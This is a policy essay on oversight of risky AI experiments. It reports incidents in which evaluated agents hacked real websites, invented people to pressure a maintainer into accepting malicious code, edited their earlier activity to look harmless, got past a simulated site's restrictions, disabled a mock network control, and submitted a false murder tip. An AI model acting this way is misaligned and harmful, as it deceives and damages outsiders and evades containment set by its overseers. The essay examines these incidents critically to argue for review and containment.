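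Registers have a similar weakness. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many US trials to post results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had met the deadline for 41 percent of 4,209 trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64 percent. The government had not fined anybody. But because the register lists trials before they begin, the researchers could name the sponsors who were late. No such list exists for experiments at AI companies.

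Carl Schneider, a law professor, argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that institutional review boards (IRBs) do more harm than good, because they delay useful research and nobody has shown that they prevent much harm. The best-known example among critics of IRBs is a Michigan project in which intensive-care units used a short checklist when inserting catheters, and infections fell sharply. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections ruled that Johns Hopkins University, which ran the project, had wrongly treated it as exempt from full review. Hospitals could have introduced the same checklist without a board's approval if nobody had set out to study the results.

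Defenders reply that review also deters researchers from proposing unethical studies, and that studies never proposed leave no record to count. GAO agreed that the effectiveness of review is hard to measure, partly because nobody has validated a method and partly because boards are only one of several protections. A research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania calls work on the question "long overdue". The defenders are probably right about the worst experiments. A board with even one attentive outsider would have had trouble approving the injection of cancer cells into patients who had not been told what they were receiving. But we can infer little from that case about whether a 286-day wait improves a low-risk study, and the critics have the better evidence on low-risk studies.

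### Whom the Common Rule covers

Under the Common Rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information, for example by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The rule applies only if a participating federal agency conducts, funds or regulates the research. Many universities voluntarily extend similar review to all their studies. A private company that funds its own chatbot research has no duty to seek such review unless another law applies, such as the FDA's rules on medical products.

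The words "living individual" also exclude the AI model. Some people who think AI systems might have welfare have proposed separate review boards for experiments on models. These boards could ask researchers to watch for signs of distress in a model and to keep any promises they make to it during a test. The proposal is voluntary and tentative, and it would not protect the people an experiment affects.

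### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left some posts with positive words out of one group's feeds and some posts with negative words out of another's, then measured the words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively, and the other group did the opposite. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word in every thousand.

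Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. The paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, made the experiment public, as journal articles had done for most of Beecher's examples. Readers were angry that nobody had asked the users for permission. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

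The experiment fits both definitions in the Common Rule, because it was meant to produce general knowledge and it manipulated what people saw. It still needed no approval, since Facebook had run it privately. Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review because Hancock had worked only with the results. The journal then printed an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the rule.

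Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and several colleagues warned in *Nature* that the outcry over Facebook's experiment would lead companies to keep theirs secret. Facebook did set up an internal review process later that year, but it chose the reviewers, and outsiders could not check which experiments they rejected. Relying on publication can discourage disclosure, because Facebook drew criticism for an experiment it described openly, while companies that ran similar tests and published nothing drew none.

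### The Zurich trial on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich did have an ethics committee. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reported that they ran an AI experiment on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling users. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments from the researchers' AI accounts. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

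The team also used a second AI model to guess users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, to make the replies more persuasive. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The year before, the faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the wider project, which included this study and three others, according to a university spokeswoman quoted in Ho (2025). It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead and broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding. Swiss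 law requires binding approval for research on disease and on how the body works, and a study of online argument is neither.

A US university with federal funding for the same study would have needed an IRB's approval. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioural experiments, but not those that deceive people who haven't agreed to be misled. The board could still have waived consent if it thought the risk was minimal and the study was impracticable without a waiver. The Zurich team argued that disclosing the AI would have made its study unfeasible, and the university later described the risks as minimal. Some boards might have agreed, because the Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with daily life, and people on a public forum already meet strangers who lie about themselves.

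Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argued in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that manipulating people by deception without their consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell said members of the Reddit forum could also no longer trust that they were arguing with people. IRBs are poorly placed to weigh this harm because the Common Rule directs them to consider risks to individual subjects, and the loss of trust also affected members who never read an AI comment. The forum's moderators noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its members, so at least part of the question could be studied more safely.

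The trial became public because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it afterwards. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the two sides exchanged messages for more than a month. The moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. They also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication. The researchers decided not to publish after the outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit. The university promised stricter review and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

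The Zurich committee identified two of the main problems in advance, the lack of information for participants and the platform's rules, but unlike an American IRB it had no power to insist that they be addressed. Many studies of Reddit may get even less scrutiny. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9 percent of the studies examined mentioned an ethics board or anything similar, though most such work analyses existing posts rather than intervening.

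### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, the day before the Reddit moderators went public, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. In one of the examples they posted online, it praised someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

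OpenAI explained the error on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had changed how the company trained the model, partly by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it went ahead based on the other results.

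No outside body had to approve OpenAI's trial of the update on a small group or its later release to everyone. OpenAI is a private company, and deciding whether to ship a product is not clearly research aimed at general knowledge. The update was not "practice" in the Belmont Report's sense either, since OpenAI did not design it solely for the good of each user. The commission that wrote the report had in mind doctors, who owe a duty to their patients even when no board reviews their work. Users exposed the faulty update within days because everyone had it, but the earlier trial became public only because OpenAI described it.

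Requiring consent for every such trial could backfire. A company that needs permission to compare two versions on a few users, but not to give the new version to everyone, may skip the comparison. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often disapprove of a randomised comparison even when they would accept either option on its own. With GPT-4o, though, the comparison measured whether users liked the model, and a flattering model can do well on that measure while harming them. An IRB's standard question about safety monitoring might have exposed this problem, but a board that took nine months to ask it would be too slow to help with a product that changes every few weeks.

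### An evaluation whose agents reach strangers

The Common Rule fits the July attack on Hugging Face even less well. OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, was arguably research, but the company was studying its agents. The people whose accounts the agents used, and the engineers who had to repair the damage, were not individuals "about whom" OpenAI was trying to learn anything. Even with federal funding, the evaluation would probably not have needed IRB approval. If OpenAI had instead told an agent to email strangers and recorded how many it could trick, those strangers would have been subjects. The definition covers people whom researchers deliberately involve, but not those whom an agent reaches against instructions.

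Two other parts of the rule come closer to covering AI trials. One section, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires review of research "undertaken without the intention of involving human subjects" when investigators later propose to involve people, but nobody at OpenAI proposed that agents should use strangers' accounts. The other requires institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". "Others" could include the owner of a website that an agent attacks, but the duty applies only to studies that the rule already covers.

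No IRB could therefore have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In medicine, the government can intervene even when the local board has failed. After Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 2001, OHRP suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. OHRP had this power because the government funded the research, and OpenAI's evaluation did not need that funding. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which the agents had broken into and which had no other role in the experiment.

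## Approval before a dangerous run or test begins

OpenAI alone decided whether ExploitGym could start, continue after an alert and resume after a breakdown. AI developers usually make these decisions themselves. Neither SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to get anyone's approval before a training run or test. Outside evaluators need a developer's help to switch off a model's safeguards, but nobody has to get permission from the owners of websites the model might reach.

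### What developers' own rules cover

Developers' main written rules are *frontier safety policies*, an idea that METR introduced in 2023. In a typical policy, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. It describes plans to evaluate models during training and before and after deployment, as well as intentions to explore oversight by third parties or boards, though these intentions give no outsider a veto.

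These policies mostly address what a model could do once people use it, so a hazardous test can fall outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. One of the models in the July attack was a research model under test that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is unclear whether this wording covers it. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company wrote in August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs because it considered them the riskiest work, but ExploitGym was neither.

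After the attack, OpenAI applied a stricter standard to its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the change to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, to gather evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August, having chosen the evidence and decided when there was enough of it.

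Smaller or shorter tests can miss behaviour that appears in a longer run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that staff had begun to use on long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. An agent has more opportunities to do something unwanted in a longer run, so good behaviour in a short trial is weak evidence that it will behave well in a long one.

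### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The operator must identify the major hazards of its own platform and show how it controls them, which is harder than showing that it followed a general list of rules.

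For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on four narrower ones: the agents can't reach outside systems, staff will notice if they do, staff will then stop the run in time, and the model rarely tries to reach those systems. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, security testers can attack the sandbox from inside, and managers can stage a false emergency to see how quickly staff respond.

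Writing the claims down makes it easier to see when one has failed. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May, the first claim was false for that set-up. When on-call staff let ExploitGym continue after a genuine alert on 27 June, the third claim looked doubtful. A company that took its safety case seriously would have had to repair the argument before launching more agents. But a rule limited to reinforcement-learning runs would have covered the training in May and not ExploitGym, which was an evaluation.

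A safety case can also be done badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the fire hazard, but the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A developer with an expensive run waiting to start has at least as strong a reason to assume that the run is safe. The safety case is therefore much more useful if someone who doesn't want the run to go ahead can read it.

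### Boards for catastrophic risk

Under other proposals, a catastrophic-risk review board would make the decision. It would resemble an IRB but would consider harm to anyone, including the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review. Stanford University has tried a mild version. From 2020, researchers who applied for certain internal AI grants had to describe the risks their projects posed to society, and the university released the money only after a faculty panel had discussed those risks with them.

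An AI review board would need a rule that leaves little room for dispute about which experiments require approval, such as any test in which an agent has internet access and reduced safeguards. In biology, the US health department set up a panel in 2017 to review experiments likely to create more dangerous pathogens before the department funded them. The panel saw only projects that the funding agency referred to it, and it received only a handful in the first five years. GAO found in 2023 that the policy did not specify clearly enough which experiments officials had to refer.

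The board would also need a way to enforce its decisions. IRBs get their power largely from federal funding, which the big AI companies don't need for their experiments. But developers control access to their models, and could refuse to switch off safeguards for an outside evaluator until a board had approved the test. OpenAI has proposed joint review of high-risk tests by third parties, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an analysis by the security vendor NSFOCUS. A second organisation would then check the plan, but both organisations would still have an interest in running the test.

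### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. It was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which agents attempt hacking challenges, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says it gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

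Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

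The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance. AISI had already given the agents internet access, so none of them broke out of the sandbox to do any of this.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after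 the fact would not be enough.

A careful reader of the plan could have spotted several of the causes beforehand. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved, although it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The faulty instructions explain only part of what happened, because in some runs agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

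Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached. AISI also said it intended to have METR do an independent review.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents would break rules when they had no legitimate way to finish a task. It told about 40 agents to retrieve the official answers to nonexistent problems and never to stop or give up. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this. The company left the model's built-in safeguards on but did not ask Epoch AI for permission.

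On 20 October the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private evaluation logs. Epoch AI noticed and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy address and 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

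The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy, got past successive restrictions and reached the live site again. From 26 October, Epoch AI took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access. In these experiments, the agents sent more than 65,000 requests to Epoch AI's servers. In a last set of tests with no network, agents tried to disable a mock control on internet access and succeeded in all three complete runs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* groups these incidents into three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

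Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests of this kind on 2 November. It admitted that it had experimented without the consent of the organisation its agents attacked and had relied too much on built-in safeguards, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Trajectory Labs now recommends complete isolation for such tests, even if the model is already public and the task is unrelated to hacking.

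According to IT之家, Trajectory Labs has also begun drafting safety standards for such experiments because the industry has no shared ones. A rule requiring consent would have mattered most on 20 October, when Epoch AI was an obvious target because the task demanded answers that only it could be expected to hold. Consent helps much less when agents pick their own victims, as they did with Hugging Face, since an evaluator can't ask permission from everyone on the internet. Protecting victims who can't be identified in advance depends on containment and on monitoring that detects the agents sooner than the victims do. Both Epoch AI and Hugging Face spotted the agents before the people running them did.

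### What a reviewer needs to see

A written protocol of a few pages would have given a reviewer a chance to catch many of these faults. It should begin with the purpose of the test, so that the reviewer can ask whether a safer test would answer the same question. For example, Trajectory Labs' last experiments showed that agents would try to remove a restriction even though the agents had no network access. The reviewer should also check that the agents can complete their task. In all three cases, at least some agents faced tasks that were impossible or that they believed were impossible. This happened by mistake at OpenAI and AISI, and on purpose at Trajectory Labs. If a task is meant to be impossible, the containment needs to be stronger from the start.

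The protocol should identify the exact model, its instructions and every safeguard the evaluator has removed. NSFOCUS argues that evaluators should weaken safety filters in stages and increase monitoring at each stage, rather than switch the filters off. This would require more runs, but staff would see the first signs of trouble while some protection remained.

A plan for network access should list what the agents can reach and why they need it, and someone should test whether the actual set-up matches the list. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports OpenAI's account of an evaluation by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a real website, which OpenAI said the model believed was part of the simulation.

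The people a test puts at risk include anyone the agents might reach by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which engineers invented a company as the target. They normally check that no real company or website has the same name, but this time they missed a little-known domain, and in a handful of runs models tried to get into it. An outside reviewer could easily have missed the domain too, but could more easily have asked why a simulated attack on an invented company needed the live internet.

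The reviewer needs to know who monitors the run, what they can see and how quickly they can act. The protocol should also contain a stopping rule like those in drug trials, because people waiting for results will find reasons to continue. It might require staff to halt the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June OpenAI's responders confirmed that the alert came from ExploitGym but allowed the run to continue, which this rule would have prevented.

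The last part is a notification plan, which names the person who will contact affected organisations and regulators and sets a deadline for doing so. The plan is much easier to agree on before anyone has an embarrassing incident to report.

### Estimating the risk of the next batch

A reviewer also needs some idea of how often agents misbehave. In AISI's figures, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be quite different; the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

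Suppose an evaluator plans 20 more runs under the same conditions. If each run has probability *p* of going wrong and the runs don't affect one another, the chance that none of *n* runs goes wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 8.2 percent, this is 0.918²⁰, or about 0.18, so the chance that at least one run goes wrong is about 82 percent. Across the range of plausible rates, that chance is between 60 and 96 percent, so nobody should approve the 20 runs on the assumption that nothing will go wrong.

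The models differed widely, which the average does not show. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 44% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0%, but possibly as high as 7% | Possibly as high as 75% |
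| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 82% |

The five other models had no bad runs, but their true rate may still be above zero. If each run independently goes bad with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit on *p*. For small rates, the limit is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 44 clean runs the limit is about 7 percent, and an evaluator needs about 300 clean runs to support a rate below 1 percent.

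Even a 1 percent rate of misbehaviour is high for a large evaluation. At that rate, a batch of 20 runs would have an 18 percent chance of including at least one misbehaving agent. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 200 of every 20,000 would misbehave. To support a rate below one in 20,000, the evaluator would need about 60,000 clean runs, more than the evaluation itself. At that scale, the argument for safety has to depend on the sandbox and the monitoring rather than a record of good behaviour.

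The range of 4.5 to 14.4 percent assumes that each run is independent, but in the July cases they were not. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents typically came across a shared message board and then joined in (METR, 2026). At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The 10 bad runs may therefore represent only a few separate decisions to misbehave, and the true uncertainty is wider than the range suggests.

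Such influence also changes the kind of accident to expect. If 20 agents were so closely linked that they either all misbehaved or all behaved, with the same average rate of 8.2 percent, the chance of any misbehavior would be 8 percent, down from 82 percent for independent agents, but all 20 would misbehave at once. Clean records also become less informative. If an evaluator collects 300 clean runs in ten linked batches of 30, there may be only ten independent observations, which support an upper limit of about 26 percent on the misbehavior rate rather than 1 percent. Testing agents one at a time doesn't solve the problem because it can't show how they behave once they interact.

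The estimate also applies only to similar tests. AISI said that it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, and 300 runs without it on tasks that agents can solve would be weak evidence of what they would do on an impossible one.

### Whether review would slow safety research

Prior review takes time and may delay work meant to make models safer. In August, OpenAI had to pause many workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that its new controls had interrupted some of that work. Delay is also risky if a company keeps using or selling a model while a test that would expose its faults awaits approval.

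Restrictions may also make a test less informative. AISI learned that Mythos 5 would try to deceive real people only because it gave its agents open internet access. Simulations are an imperfect substitute. Trajectory Labs' agents recognised that they were on a copy of Epoch AI's site, and agents that recognise a simulation may behave differently in it. This loss of information is a serious drawback, and it is why AISI wants network controls that keep its tests realistic. But the maintainer AISI's agent tried to manipulate had not agreed to take part, and evaluators can recruit willing targets instead, as Trajectory Labs eventually did.

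Accidents also delay research. AISI shut down all related evaluations and blocked its staff from the most capable models, while Trajectory Labs stopped a whole line of work. Nobody knows whether review would have taken less time than these stoppages, because neither organisation tried it. But several of the faults were simple enough that a colleague reading the protocol could have found them in a day.

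The delay would be smaller if the depth of review depended on the test. A colleague's check might be enough for an isolated test on a task that agents can solve. A test with internet access, reduced safeguards or contact with outsiders would go to reviewers who don't report to the team running it. Reviewers could also approve a set-up once for many runs, and review it again only if the model, the safeguards or the network changed. Under that rule, AISI would have had to review its decision on internet access again when it began to test stronger models.

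## What developers publish and what they withhold

Developers rarely need outside approval for a hazardous run, so most people first learn of one from the developer, after it has happened. Developers disclose these runs mainly through system cards for new models, periodic risk reports, incident reports and notices of paused training, and they choose what to include in each.

### System cards

A *system card* reports how a developer tested a new model and what risks it found. OpenAI's cards, for instance, cover the severe risks that the company tracks and name outside testers such as AISI.

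Developers usually give readers scores and a conclusion, but rarely enough information to check either. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares what readers would need with what they usually get. For example, if a card claims that outside testers found the model gave no help with weapons of mass destruction "above threshold", a reader needs the test protocol and the reason for choosing that threshold to judge the claim. Developers almost never publish either.

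Developers also leave gaps in what they disclose about training. The paper cites a 2025 index of developers' transparency in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill the test measures.

Companies publish a card when they release a model, so readers also learn little from cards about models used only internally. The research model in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was not going to have one. Other voluntary disclosures can be even vaguer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a reporting scheme in which companies describe their own practices, OpenAI explains in general terms that human experts, automated tools and an external network attack its models to find weaknesses.

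### Risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It discloses an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. The first edition, published in February, describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude to write code. These reports therefore cover much of the internal use that system cards leave out.

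The August report also revealed a serious gap in safeguards during training. Developers pay people to chat with a model and rate its answers, then train the model on the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that recruited them could not have screened out even a low-level attacker. Anthropic also kept no log of suspicious chats.

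Anthropic later had another of its models search the chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 1,135 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that finding it made it more likely that others remained undiscovered.

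The February report had missed all this because Anthropic had not considered its feedback platforms a source of risk. It had rated the risk as very low, and in August Anthropic revised that February rating to low. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but readers in February could not have known that anything was missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the company had volunteered alarming information it could have withheld, and that his view was moderately positive "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can confirm from the report alone.

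### Notices of paused training

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, it announced which kind of work it had stopped and why. Such notices are useful mainly because people can cite them to press other developers to do the same. The Office of Representative Casar, a US congressman, noted in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had held back its largest planned run, and asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable runs until an outside review of Anthropic's own incidents was complete.

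But an outsider can't easily check that a run has stopped, or find out what the model did before it stopped.

### Anthropic's reports of July and October

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reported that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a closed simulation. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. PBS quoted the company's defence that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do, which justifies the tests but not the internet connection.

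Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of testing infrastructure and procedures than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what its developers intend. GovTech (2026) reported one detail that supports this view: a model that had scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company stopped when it realised the company was real. If the infrastructure was at fault, Anthropic needs better network controls, but if the models were, it also needs to change how it trains them. Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an independent review, but until that was finished, readers had only the company's diagnosis.

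The congressman's letter listed questions that Anthropic had not answered. It asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, its testing partner, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. An incident report that starts with the discovery omits this information, which would show whether Anthropic had missed warnings, as OpenAI did in May and June.

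On 9 October, Anthropic published a report about cases it considered much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It had begun reviewing transcripts in July, starting with hacking tests, and then widened the search to other work in which Claude could have reached the internet. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models exploiting a flaw in a university's server, reaching public data that normally costs money and submitting forms they should not have. At least one case came from a researcher's everyday internal use of a model, which a review limited to tests would have missed.

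The report did not name any of the affected organisations because some of them had asked it not to, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Two of them came forward anyway. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process the applications because they were all incomplete.

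It is less clear when the agents submitted the visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says only that it happened "across May and August". *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), published on the partisan site PJ Media, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the last to May 2026, citing a State Department official. If that is right, most of them went unreported for more than 13 months. If the August applications were instead submitted in 2026, they went unreported for between five and ten weeks.

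The Philadelphia police said they were the other organisation. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

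Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The company thought the model had been producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, and that this and the other cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police objected to the tip and also called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

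### Google and Meta

By October, Google and Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing such incidents, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts from the four developers but did not describe or date Meta's.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar dates the breach to May and puts Google's delay at roughly four months. Both figures can be right if Google learned of the breach around July and confirmed it around September.

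### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent was researching what the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. It took internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

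Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time, based on documents that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs that followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to hear of it.

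Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admitting that it "should have handled our response better". The apology also covered three other agencies whose systems OpenAI's models had entered without authorisation: the national health statistics institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department.

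Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

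OpenAI's notice was inaccurate despite the extra month. In its email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). In its later apology, it said the model had accessed some, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Services Australia could have changed those credentials 18 days earlier if the first notice had mentioned them. A brief warning in August, corrected as the review went on, would have served the agency better than a late and inaccurate notice.

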